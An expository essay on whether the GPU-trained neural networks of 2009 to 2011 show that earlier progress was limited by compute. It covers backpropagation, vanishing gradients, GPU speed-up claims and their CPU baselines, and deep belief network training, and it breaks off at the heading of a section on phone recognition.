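# GPU-trained neural networks of 2009 to 2011 as evidence that progress had been limited by computing power

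## Neural networks in 2009 and what a compute limit would mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the name of a digit, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers on the connections between units, and training means finding good values for them. Between 2009 and 2011 a few research groups moved this training from ordinary processors to graphics cards (GPUs), whose many small processors do the same operation on many numbers at once. Their networks set records on handwritten digits and won contests in recognising traffic signs and handwriting. Most of the algorithms were decades old, so the results looked like evidence that neural networks had been limited all along by compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training. Compute is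 measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) or in hours on stated hardware. The strength of this evidence depends on what else could have been holding the networks back.

### The networks and their main rival

The plainest type is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, writes the output of layer k as

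h^k = tanh(b^k + W^k h^(k−1))

Here h^(k−1) is the list of outputs from the layer below (h^0 is the input itself), W^k is a table of weights, b^k is a list of offsets, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Without tanh, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is called deep. Even a small digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a first hidden layer of 1,000 units needs 784,000 weights.

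Backpropagation is the standard method of computing how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. The network computes its output for a labelled example, and a formula measures how far that output is from the right answer. The chain rule of calculus then gives, layer by layer from the output back to the input, how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Training adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the procedure with the next example. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, helped to make the method popular and reported that hidden units come to represent important features of the task. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, as Schmidhuber notes in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). The computation needed for training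 therefore grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of examples processed, counting each example again on every epoch (one pass through the training set).

A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image, and further layers shrink the resulting maps. On the digit image above, a filter of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights, while a fully connected unit has 784. But the filter fits in 576 positions, so applying it takes 14,400 multiplications. A CNN therefore has few weights to learn from the data but does a lot of arithmetic for each of them, which matters when judging what the graphics cards contributed.

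The main rival to neural networks was the support vector machine (SVM), which classifies a new example by comparing it with stored training examples, using a similarity function called a kernel, and adding up the weighted results. Training an SVM has a single best solution that standard optimisation finds, a guarantee that neural networks lacked. But an SVM is a shallow model, and shallow models can need far more parameters than deep ones to represent some functions. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with the parity function, which indicates whether a string of d ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. To represent it, an SVM with the common Gaussian kernel needs on the order of 2^d examples and parameters. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of d² parameters, and a network with about log₂ d layers needs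 on the order of d. For 20 digits, ignoring constant factors, these come to about a million, 400 and 20.

Depth was attractive in theory, but in practice it led to the vanishing gradient problem, which Hochreiter analysed in a 1991 diploma thesis. As the error signal passes back through the network, each layer multiplies it by the weights and by the slope of the squeezing function. The logistic function, another common S-shaped curve, has a slope of at most one quarter. With weights near 1, a signal passing back through five such layers along a single path shrinks to at most (1/4)^5, about a thousandth of its size, so the weights in the lowest layers hardly change. With large weights, the signal can explode instead. Many researchers concluded that backpropagation could not train deep networks.

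A weight that changes too slowly needs more training steps, which a faster machine can supply. Schmidhuber puts GPU-based computers of 2014 at a million times the power of early-1990s desktops, enough to carry errors a few layers further down in reasonable time, but he adds that this does not fundamentally solve the problem. If each layer slows learning by a factor of four, a million times more steps makes up for ten layers at most, which is far too few to train a network of a hundred layers.

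In 2009 neural networks were strong in only a few areas. SVMs and other non-neural methods had dominated practical pattern recognition for about a decade, and the best vision systems fed largely hand-engineered features into a simple classifier. CNNs were among the best readers of handwritten characters. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) gives the record on MNIST, the standard benchmark of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, as 0.39% error, held by a CNN. It gives 0.70% for a plain MLP with one hidden layer of 800 units. Networks that read a sequence step by step won three contests in connected handwriting in 2009. Apart from CNNs, Bengio knew of no successful training of deep networks before 2006. That year researchers introduced the deep belief network (DBN), which is built one layer at a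 time from unlabelled data, with each layer trained as a restricted Boltzmann machine (a simple two-layer model of its input). Setting the weights this way before training on labelled examples is called pretraining, and it was the main reason for the renewed excitement about deep networks.

### Four explanations of the modest results

Some researchers at the time thought that a lack of computing power was limiting progress. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, complained that training could take weeks on a single processor, so researchers built small models or used a fraction of their examples. They estimated that four published DBNs had between 1.6 and 3.8 million adjustable parameters, and they wanted to train models with 100 million. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) traces the shortage to the field's early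 days, when researchers knew that longer chains of intermediate units might help but abandoned much of the work because they lacked computing power. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, blames the design of ordinary processors as well as their speed. Multiplying large tables of numbers quickly used up the limited bandwidth between processor and memory, which Hooker says made it impossible to train deep networks with multiple layers. That goes too far, since CNNs with five or more layers were in commercial use in the 1990s, well before anyone trained one on a graphics card.

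Perhaps the networks had enough computing power but too few labelled examples. People have to label the training images, and a network with a million weights and 60,000 images can memorise them without learning anything that applies to new ones. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* that the internet sharply lowered the cost of collecting and labelling data over the same decades in which computation became cheap. If data was the limit, a graphics card alone would only have made the networks memorise faster.

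Poor training methods are a third candidate, and in 2009 they had the best experimental support. Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers had generally found deep networks "not better, and often worse" than networks with one or two hidden layers, and suspected that training from random starting weights got stuck near poor solutions. A later experiment, which Bengio describes, tested this with a nearly unlimited supply of data. It trained a network with three hidden layers on ten million digit images, generated by shifting, rotating and rescaling real ones. One run used all ten million for ordinary training, while another used the first 2.5 million for pretraining. The pretrained network ended with clearly lower error, although it had received fewer labelled examples and no more images in total.

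That is hard to explain by a shortage of data alone. It also counts somewhat against a shortage of compute alone, because the network without pretraining seemed to have settled at its worse level. This evidence is limited because ten million images amount to about 167 epochs of MNIST, and Cireşan and colleagues asked a year later whether deep MLPs really don't work or just need more training time. Bengio also calls the sticking points "apparent" local minima, where training stalls but a stronger optimiser might escape.

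The last explanation is that neural networks were limited in principle, so no amount of compute, data or better training would help. The strictest version of this had already been disproved. Minsky and Papert had proved that shallow networks could not represent certain functions, but a later theorem showed that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem does not give the number of units needed or guarantee that backpropagation will find the weights, so the debate shifted to what networks could learn.

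Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, made the best case for a limit on learning. Let f(x; D) be the answer a network gives to input x after training on data set D, let E[y|x] be the best possible answer, and let E_D stand for the average over all the training sets one might have drawn. Then

E_D[(f(x; D) − E[y|x])²] = (E_D[f(x; D)] − E[y|x])² + E_D[(f(x; D) − E_D[f(x; D)])²]

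The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that remains on average because the model has the wrong shape for the problem. The second is the variance, which measures how much the answer depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. A flexible network has low bias and high variance, and reducing the variance takes more examples. They argued that hard perception problems require so many examples that learning from scratch is not feasible, and that fast hardware does "not help here" because the problem is the size of the training set. Designers would therefore have to build the important properties into the network.

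They concede that learning is "theoretically achievable", so their objection is that there is too little data. They treated this shortage as permanent because it was so severe, and anything that makes examples easier to obtain weakens their argument. Their evidence also came from small experiments. On handwritten numerals of 16 by 16 pixels, a backpropagation network did about as well as a method that copies the answer of the most similar stored images. That method first measured similarity by counting differing pixels, and it improved significantly when they instead measured how far one numeral had to bend to match another. This shows that a well-chosen representation helps. But the networks had only about twenty hidden units at most, so someone who believed that computing power was the limit would have expected disappointing results from them.

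A limit can also seem real because researchers believe in it and so don't try to exceed it. According to Leech and colleagues, researchers misapplied statistical learning theory, concluded that large networks must overfit (memorise instead of generalising), and so kept to small ones.

### When two inputs need each other

More than one of these explanations can be true. Leech and colleagues call the explanation based on falling hardware costs reductive and incomplete, but they still count cheap computation and data as a key condition of what followed. Hooker appeals to the Anna Karenina principle, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, which holds that an effort fails if it lacks any one of the many things it needs to succeed.

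The principle makes it hard to divide the credit between compute and data. As an invented example, suppose that a network starts with 4% error, and that its error equals 4% divided by the growth factor of compute or data, whichever is smaller.

| | Original data | Four times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute | 4% | 4% |
| Four times the compute | 4% | 1% |

Extra data alone does nothing, because the network is too small, or the training run too short, to use it. Extra compute alone does nothing, because a bigger network memorises the same images. Together they cut the error rate by three percentage points. Compute appears to account for all of that gain if it is added after the data, and for none of it if it is added first. In real cases each input usually helps a little by itself, but the share of a gain that came from compute still can't be determined without specifying how much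 data there was.

A network is compute-limited when affordable compute is the main limit on its performance, so that more compute improves results with the method and data unchanged. Only the top right cell of the table fits this definition. A researcher in the top left cell could try a bigger network and then more data, see no improvement from either, and reasonably conclude that neural networks had reached their limit.

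### Four tests for the compute explanation

A record set on a graphics card is therefore weak evidence by itself. To support the compute explanation, a result should pass four tests.

1. The method is an old one. When new hardware and a new training technique arrive together, the technique may have done the work. Backpropagation on a plain MLP passes easily, and a DBN, with its pretraining from 2006, much less so.

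2. Results improve with network size or training time when data and method are fixed. This takes several runs, because one big network with a low error leaves open whether a small one would have done as well. It is also harder to arrange than it sounds. If a program keeps generating deformed copies of the training images, a longer run also means more distinct images.

3. Rival methods given the same compute gain less. If SVMs had improved just as much on the same cards, cheap compute would explain why pattern recognition got better, but not why neural networks had trailed. Published comparisons rarely settle this, because, as Leech and colleagues observe, they generally make no adjustment for how much optimisation each method received. It can decide the ranking, too. Raina and colleagues cite language modelling and spelling correction, where simple models beat newer, more complex ones just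 because they were cheap enough to train on orders of magnitude more text.

4. The result could not be had cheaply. If a small network with better starting weights reaches the same error on an ordinary processor in an afternoon, the field was not waiting for hardware. The cheap recipe may turn up only years later, and then the earlier researchers were short of compute given what they knew, and short of the recipe given what was there to be found.

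Refuting the limit in principle takes much less evidence, since one network that does what networks supposedly cannot do is enough, however much computing its training took. Such a success doesn't show which of the other three explanations is right, because a group that succeeds in 2010 typically has more compute than its predecessors of 1992, more training images (real or generated) and two more decades of advice on how to train. Any of these, or all of them together, could have been what was missing earlier.

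The refutation also applies only to the task tested, recognizing isolated digits. Geman and colleagues had in mind the much harder task of recognizing objects in real scenes, where lighting, angle and background vary. CNNs are also consistent with their view, because a filter that repeats across the image is the kind of built-in structure they recommended, and they cited early convolutional work in support. A plain MLP is harder to reconcile with their argument because it has no such structure, although a designer who trains it on deformed images still supplies some prior knowledge through the data.

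## How graphics cards made training faster

The amount of extra compute a graphics card supplied is hard to establish. The speed-ups that researchers published for neural networks between 2004 and 2010 range from almost nothing to more than a hundredfold, and much of that spread comes from the ordinary processors the cards were compared with. The cards did have a real advantage, which came from the kind of arithmetic used in training.

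### Training as matrix multiplication

A graphics card works out the colour of every pixel on a screen many times a second. Each pixel's colour can be worked out without waiting for the results for other pixels, so the card can work on many at once.

A layer of a neural network is a similar job. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, lined up many inputs as the columns of a table X, so that a whole layer became one product of two tables, or matrices:

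M = W X + B

The entry in row i, column j of M is the total for unit i on example j. W holds the weights and B holds the offsets. The program then applies the squeezing function to each entry of M separately. With 1,000 units, 1,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, M has a million entries. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, and can be computed independently of the others.

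Backpropagation adds two more products of the same kind. To pass the error back to the layer below, the program multiplies the error signals by the same weights with rows and columns swapped. To find how each weight should change, it multiplies each unit's error by each input the unit received. The other calculations are small by comparison. For one MNIST image, a first layer of 1,000 units needs 784,000 multiplications per product but applies the squeezing function only 1,000 times.

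Graphics cards suit online training, which updates the weights after every example, less well. X then has only one column, so the card fetches each weight from memory and uses it for only one multiplication. The card can still do much of the work in parallel, but memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed.

CNNs need an extra step, which Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) called unrolling in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. The program copies the image patch under the filter at each position into its own column, and a single matrix product then applies all the filters at every position. With a filter of 5 by 5 pixels, the 784 pixels of a digit image become a table of 14,400 numbers. This uses a lot of memory but lets the program use existing fast routines for matrix multiplication. The later deep-learning framework Caffe used the same method,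 as its developers note in BAIR's *Caffeinated Convolution*.

A graphics card speeds up neural network training by dividing up the arithmetic within each update of the weights. Spreading the training examples across many ordinary computers works less well because, as Raina and colleagues explain, each update starts from the result of the previous one. The computers would have to exchange weights after every small batch, and they would spend much of their time waiting for one another. Some other methods, including linear SVMs, avoid these delays because each machine can process its own share of the examples before the results are combined.

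### The GTX 280

Experiments from this period repeatedly used Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, released in June 2008. It has 1 GB of memory and 240 cores running at 1.3 GHz, well under half the clock speed of a good desktop processor of the time. An ordinary processor devotes much of its chip to large caches (fast stores for recently used data) and to circuits that predict which instruction comes next. These make a single chain of instructions run quickly. The card omits most of this circuitry to make room for more arithmetic units.

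The 240 cores are grouped into 30 multiprocessors of eight cores each, and programs must follow this division. The programmer splits the work into blocks, and each block into threads. The card assigns each block to one multiprocessor, whose cores run the threads. In Raina and colleagues' scheme, a block can handle one training example, with each thread handling one of its elements. Threads in the same block can exchange results through 16 KB of very fast shared memory, while different blocks run independently. When one block is waiting for data, the multiprocessor switches to another that is ready, so a program needs thousands of threads to keep all 240 cores busy.

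The card's main memory could supply over 100 GB a second, several times as much as a desktop processor got from its own. To reach that speed, neighbouring threads had to read neighbouring numbers, so that the hardware could fetch them together. The connection between the card and the rest of the computer was far slower. In an example that Raina and colleagues give, multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 took roughly 20 milliseconds. They attribute 0.5% of that time to computation and the rest to transferring data. Transfer did take most of the time, but their figure for computation looks too low. The product takes about two billion operations, which need at least 2 milliseconds at the card's theoretical maximum of 933 billion a second, or a tenth of the total.

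A training program that moved its weights between main memory and the card for every update would waste nearly all of the card's speed. The program can avoid this by keeping the weights on the card throughout training and copying examples over occasionally in large chunks. The network must then fit in the card's memory. A hundred million weights at four bytes each take up 400 MB, which leaves room for examples and intermediate results on a 1 GB card. Three hundred million would not fit, because they would take up 1.2 GB.

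### From pixel shaders to CUDA

Until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a graphics card for other kinds of computation had to write the computation as a drawing task. Oh and Jung stored the matrices W and X as textures, the images that a game pastes onto surfaces, and had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For each pixel, a small program called a pixel shader multiplied a row of W by a column of X and stored the total as the pixel's colour.

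Their network detected text in images by classifying each pixel from the 11-by-11-pixel window around it. It ran about 20 times faster on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro than on a processor they do not name. The speedup applied only to running a trained network, since they did no training on the card. Creating the textures took nearly nine tenths of the card's time, and the matrix multiplication and activation function took the rest.

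Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a neural network on a graphics card. They wanted to speed up training for handwriting recognition, which could take three weeks or more for one language. They kept the weights of a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer on the card and sent it MNIST images in groups of 1,000. The connection between the computer and the card carried 1 GB a second towards the card and much less in the other direction, so the card had to do a lot of arithmetic on each number it received. Training with N hidden units takes about 3N multiplications and additions per input number, and they concluded that N had to be at least 300 for the connection not to limit the card's speed.

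The speedups were modest. An Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained a network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast as a basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, but only 1.3 times as fast with 200 hidden units. The ATI Radeon X800 was 7 times as fast, but it calculated with 24-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Training adds up many tiny changes to the weights, and the less precise numbers lost too many of them, so the network ended up with about twice the error rate.

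Steinkraus and colleagues had also considered SVMs, decision trees and several other methods, but rejected them because they needed too much access to memory. This suggests rival methods would have gained less from the graphics cards of 2005. By 2008, however, other researchers had published a fast way to train SVMs on graphics processors. For CNNs, Chellapilla and colleagues reported speed-ups of 3.1 to 4.1 times on character recognition in 2006, again using pixel shaders.

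In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its cards in a language much like C. A programmer could write an ordinary function and have the card run it in thousands of threads. CUDA also let programs use the card's fast shared memory, through which threads could pass results to each other. Pixel shaders could not do this, so Steinkraus and colleagues had needed several passes just to add up a row of numbers.

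Larger speed-ups soon followed. Guzhva, Dolenko and Persiantsev (2009), in *Multifold Acceleration of Neural Network Computations Using GPU*, trained several MLPs at once on a GTX 260 and reported a 50-fold speed-up over CPU code that they described as highly optimised. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported larger gains with CNNs. One of their largest networks took four input maps of 512 by 512 pixels, far bigger than a digit image. A training pass took 34.1 milliseconds per example on a GTX 285, a slightly faster relative of the GTX 280, and 3,751.8 milliseconds on an Intel Core i7 940, a 110-fold speed-up. Across all the networks they tried, the speed-up was between 95-fold and 115-fold.

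Much of the speedup came from careful use of the card's shared memory. It is too small to hold even one map, so Scherer and Behnke moved a narrow window down the map, replacing two rows of pixels at a time and using each pixel 128 times before discarding it. After that, the speed depended on the card's arithmetic rather than its memory.

They also changed parts of the old method to suit the graphics card. They merged filtering and shrinking into one step, which cut the memory for each map to a quarter, and chose filters of 8 by 8 pixels partly because 64 weights suit 64 threads. Training worked best with batches in multiples of 30, one example for each multiprocessor. One of their networks reached 8.6% error on NORB, a benchmark of photographed toy objects, but they did not compare this with the results of other methods.

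Some CNNs gained less. In 2010 Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig found that a graphics card made training and running CNNs 2 to 24 times faster, depending on the network's layout.

### The choice of baseline

Scherer and Behnke state that their 110-fold speedup is relative to a single-threaded processor program. The program used only one of the chip's four cores, and they left its optimisation to the compiler.

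*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) lists peak speeds for the GTX 280 and for the Core i7-960, a close relative of the processor that Scherer and Behnke used. Each of the i7-960's four cores can apply one instruction to four numbers at once, but only if the program uses that ability.

| How the program uses the Core i7-960 | Peak, billion operations per second | Lead of a GTX 280 at 933 billion |
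|---|---|---|
| One core, one number at a time | 6.4 | 146 times |
| Four cores, one number at a time | 25.6 | 36 times |
| Four cores, four numbers at a time | 102.4 | 9 times |

Every row uses the same hardware. When arithmetic limits speed, a speedup of much more than nine means that the program used a smaller share of the processor's capacity than of the card's. Lee and colleagues found that using all four cores made most programs three to four times faster. That alone would reduce a speedup of 110 to around 30, and instructions that process four numbers at once could reduce it further if the compiler had not already used them.

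The early papers contain direct evidence of the same effect. Steinkraus and colleagues also ran their network with Intel's library of tuned matrix routines, which made the Pentium 4 2.2 times as fast. Compared with the tuned processor, the card was therefore about 1.5 times as fast at 1,000 hidden units and slower at 200. Chellapilla and colleagues made their processor code 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast by unrolling and using a tuned library, which left the card only about a third faster.

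A processor baseline can be weak even when it uses a tuned library. Raina and colleagues used such a library on a dual-core processor, and their GTX 280 graphics card was still 12 to 72 times as fast, with the largest speed-ups on the largest networks. They attribute this to the card's efficiency with large matrices. But when the network grew from 4 million weights to 37 million, the speed-up rose from 16 to 68 mostly because the processor's time per weight rose by a factor of 3.6, while the card's fell only slightly.

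Speedups can look even larger when measured on a single operation. The University of Alaska Fairbanks lecture notes *Neural Network processing on the GPU* report a 200-fold speedup for the squeezing function. According to the notes, this comparison is unfair because the compiler was weak, the processor was an old Pentium 4, and the card has the necessary function built into its hardware. The squeezing function is also a tiny part of the work in a large layer.

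Lee and colleagues at Intel compared the two kinds of chip using good code on both. Over 14 computing tasks, the GTX 280 graphics card was on average only 2.5 times as fast as the Core i7-960 processor. Two of the tasks, sorting and a physics calculation for games, ran faster on the processor. In the tasks that matter most for neural networks, the card was 3.9 times as fast at matrix multiplication (364 billion operations a second against 94 billion) and 2.8 times as fast at filtering images. These figures leave out the time taken to move data to and from the card, which would have reduced its lead. Lee and colleagues also examined an earlier claim of a 114-fold speedup for a fluid simulation, and found that it fell to 5-fold once they had reorganised the processor program.

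Andy Keane, Nvidia's general manager of GPU computing, called the study "just bad science", according to Computerworld's *Battle lines drawn over parallel processing*. Nvidia complained that Intel had not published its code or data, so nobody could repeat the tests, and pointed to ten customers who had documented gains of 100 times or more. The complaint is fair, but the customers' gains prove little, because the dispute is over whether such comparisons used good processor code.

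Another objection was that Intel had tested Nvidia's previous generation of cards instead of the new one, Fermi, according to TechSpot's *Intel GeForce GTX 280 is only 14x faster than Core i7960*. bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010) adds that the card dated from June 2008 and the processor from October 2009, giving Intel a 16-month advantage.

Keane also asked whether Intel's tuning resembled the code that people run in practice, and HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance* called this a good point. For a researcher whose existing program used one core, a hundredfold gain was real, since an experiment that had taken three months now took a day. The gain is weaker evidence that progress in neural networks had depended on new hardware. If careful programming could bring an ordinary processor to within a factor of about four of a graphics card's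 speed, then researchers had been held back partly by a lack of time or skill to write that code. Writing good code for graphics cards was also hard work, but from 2009 people were willing to do it.

Intel had an obvious interest in reporting a small speedup, just as Nvidia had in reporting a large one. The 2005 results are useful because they also point to a small speedup and came from people with no reason to play down graphics cards. Buck, one of the three authors, had moved to Nvidia by the time the paper appeared.

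The 40-fold speed-up that Cireşan and colleagues reported for MLPs in 2010 is probably due in part to its baseline as well. They trained online, so memory speed mattered most, and on the two tasks in Intel's study that depended only on memory speed, the graphics card was about five times faster. Their processor was an older model, so the fair figure may be higher than five, but it is unlikely to be forty. They considered using instructions that process four numbers at once but decided that a gain of at most fourfold was not enough, and they said that spreading the work over several cores "is not easy either". Using both methods on a four-core chip could in theory have made training 16 times faster, at least while the data arrived fast enough.

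### Speed-ups as years of progress

Computers were getting cheaper and faster anyway, so another way to judge a speed-up is to ask how long a researcher would otherwise have had to wait for it. If computing power per euro grows by a factor G every ten years, a speed-up of S is worth

years = 10 × log S / log G

Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. A 50-fold speed-up would take about 8.5 years at the lower rate and about 5.7 years at the higher one.

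| Speed-up | Where it comes from | Years if G = 100 | Years if G = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Steinkraus and colleagues, against the tuned library | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3.9 | Lee and colleagues, matrix multiplication | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | Guzhva and colleagues, several MLPs at once | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| 110 | Scherer and Behnke, against one core | 10.2 | 6.8 |

The waiting time grows with the logarithm of the speedup, so estimates of the wait differ less than estimates of the speedup. A speedup of 110 is 28 times a speedup of 3.9, but the corresponding wait is only about three and a half times as long. Even the highest figure puts the graphics cards only about a decade ahead of the trend. So if the networks of 2010 could not have run on anything less than a graphics card, ordinary progress would have made them possible by about 2020 at the latest.

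The same formula gives a rough correction for the age of Intel's processor. Sixteen months of progress would make a processor about 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast, so in matrix multiplication the GTX 280 might have been 7 to 10 times as fast as a well-programmed processor of the same age, instead of 3.9 times. That is still far less than 100 times.

All of this assumes that a program benefits from new hardware as it arrives, which was becoming less true. Raina and colleagues pointed out that the clock speed of single processors had begun to hit a power limit, and manufacturers were adding cores instead. A program that used only one core missed most of the resulting growth in computing power. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that the processor cores of about 1998 were at least 20 times slower than those of 2010, which is a speed-up of about 12-fold per decade. At that rate, the same single-core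 program could have needed up to 16 years of hardware improvements to run 50 times faster.

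## Deep belief networks on GPUs, from images to speech

Deep belief networks suited graphics cards because pretraining takes many passes through unlabelled data and nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication. In 2009 Raina and colleagues used a graphics card to train networks about 25 times the size of the largest earlier one they listed, but they measured only training time. The evidence on accuracy came from speech recognition, where pretrained networks had error rates up to a third lower than those of well-tuned competing systems.

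### How a restricted Boltzmann machine learns

A DBN is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, which learn to represent patterns in it. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect to one another. In the simplest version each unit is either on (1) or off (0). In 2009 Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, described the machine by its energy, a number that depends on the visible states v and the hidden states h:

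E(v, h) = −Σ_ij W_ij v_i h_j − Σ_i c_i v_i − Σ_j b_j h_j

W_ij is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, and c_i and b_j are offsets. The probability of a combination of states is proportional to exp(−E(v, h)), so lower energy means higher probability. A positive weight lowers the energy when both its units are on, which makes that combination more likely. Training adjusts the weights, without using labels, to give high probability to data like the training examples.

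Because units within a layer do not connect, each hidden unit depends only on the visible units, and the reverse:

P(h_j = 1 | v) = σ(b_j + Σ_i W_ij v_i)

P(v_i = 1 | h) = σ(c_i + Σ_j W_ij h_j)

Here σ is the logistic function. The sums are the same as in a layer of an MLP, so a graphics card handles them equally well.

The ideal change to a weight compares two averages:

ΔW_ij = η(⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_model)

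The first is how often units i and j are on together when the visible units hold training examples. The second is how often they are on together when the machine produces examples of its own, and η sets the size of the step. Computing the second average exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the machine. Contrastive divergence replaces it with a cheap approximation:

1. Set the visible units to a training example and switch each hidden unit on or off at random, using the probabilities above.
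2. Use those hidden states to reconstruct the visible units.
3. Work out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.

The update then becomes

ΔW_ij = η(⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_1)

where the subscript 1 marks the average after one round of reconstruction. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pixel and a hidden unit are on together in 30% of the training examples but in only 20% of the reconstructions. With η = 0.1 the weight rises by 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.01, which makes the pair more likely to come on together next time.

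To build a DBN, a program trains one RBM on the data, freezes its weights, and uses the activity of its hidden units as the training data for a second RBM, and so on upwards. The justification starts from the fact that an RBM defines the probability of an example as

p(v) = Σ_h p(h) p(v | h)

The second RBM keeps the first one's p(v | h) but replaces p(h), its distribution over hidden units, with a better one. Mohamed and colleagues note that this raises a lower bound on the probability of the training data. It does not guarantee better classification.

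For classification, the researcher adds an output layer and trains the whole stack on labelled examples with backpropagation, a stage known as fine-tuning. The result is an ordinary deep MLP whose initial weights came from a DBN, though speech researchers continued to call it a DBN. Their results are therefore also evidence about deep MLPs, as long as one can tell how much the pretraining added.

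### A hundred million weights

Raina and colleagues reported 12-fold to 72-fold speed-ups from running contrastive divergence on small patches cut from photographs of natural scenes, updating the weights after every 192 patches. Their dual-core processor ran at 3.16 GHz. The times below are for a million patches. The operation rates derived from these times assume about ten operations per weight for each patch. This count includes three passes through the weights and two sets of products for the averages, each requiring one multiplication and one addition per weight.

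| Visible × hidden units | Processor, seconds | Card, seconds | Speed-up | Processor, billion operations per second | Card, billion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 | 12 | 153 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 | 14 | 228 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 | 3.9 | 268 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 | 3.6 | 261 |

The largest restricted Boltzmann machine that Raina and colleagues tested had 45 million weights. Training it on a million image patches took 29 minutes on the GPU and about 35 hours on the CPU. They wanted to use tens of millions of examples, and training on 20 million would have taken less than ten hours on the GPU and 29 days on the CPU.

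Much of that gap came from the processor code, which became less efficient as the networks grew. If each of this machine's two cores could do eight operations per clock cycle, like those of the Core i7-960 in Intel's study, their combined peak was about 51 billion operations a second. They reached 7% of that peak on the largest network, while the card reached 28% of its own. On the network of 1,024 by 4,096 units, the same two cores had reached 14 billion operations a second. At that rate, they would have been 19 times slower than the card on the largest network instead of 72.6 times, and the 20 million patches would have taken about a week.

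Fully connected layers become unwieldy on larger pictures, so Raina and colleagues also tried overlapping patches. They divided an image of 144 by 144 pixels into patches of 24 by 24, spaced 8 pixels apart, and gave each patch 192 hidden units. Unlike a CNN, this model has separate weights at every position, 28 million in all. The card was 9.4 times as fast as the processor, and 10.1 times as fast on a bigger model with 54 million weights. They attribute the lower speed-up to the many small matrices, which the card handled inefficiently. The processor also ran at over 8 billion operations a second, more than twice its rate on the largest fully connected network.

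They stacked further layers on such patches and could train the resulting DBN, with four hidden layers and 96 million parameters, in around a day. They estimated that the same job would take several weeks on a CPU. They admit that their comparison with earlier DBNs of a few million parameters is rough, because they picked papers that gave enough detail to count the parameters, and the networks in those papers may not have been the largest their researchers could build.

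They tested a second unsupervised method, sparse coding, which describes each image as a sum of a few learned building blocks. The card was 5 to 15 times as fast as the processor, but it ran a new algorithm in which each thread adjusted one coefficient, while the processor ran an existing Matlab program. The speed-up therefore reflects both better hardware and a better-suited method.

Raina and colleagues trained no classifier on their large networks and reported no error rate in these experiments, so nobody could tell from the results whether 96 million parameters worked better than 4 million. They expected larger networks to work better, partly because earlier work on sparse coding had found a kind of selective response, also known from the visual system, that appeared only in large models. Their experiments showed that computing power had been limiting the size of DBNs, but this explains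 the networks' modest results only if larger networks also perform better.

At the same conference, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), a group that also included Ng, made DBNs practical for large images without relying on faster hardware. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, they used the same filters at every position, as a CNN does, and shrank the maps between layers. Without the shared filters, computing the hidden units of a three-layer network on images of 200 by 200 pixels would have taken more than 100 times as long, a larger factor than any speed-up in the table above.

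They trained two layers on unlabelled natural scenes and used the outputs as features for an SVM that classified photographs from Caltech-101, which has about a hundred object categories. With 30 labelled images per category, adding the second layer raised accuracy from 60.5% to 65.4%, but the best comparable system with hand-designed features scored 66.2%. So in 2009, DBNs for photographs were only catching up with other methods.

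### Phone recognition

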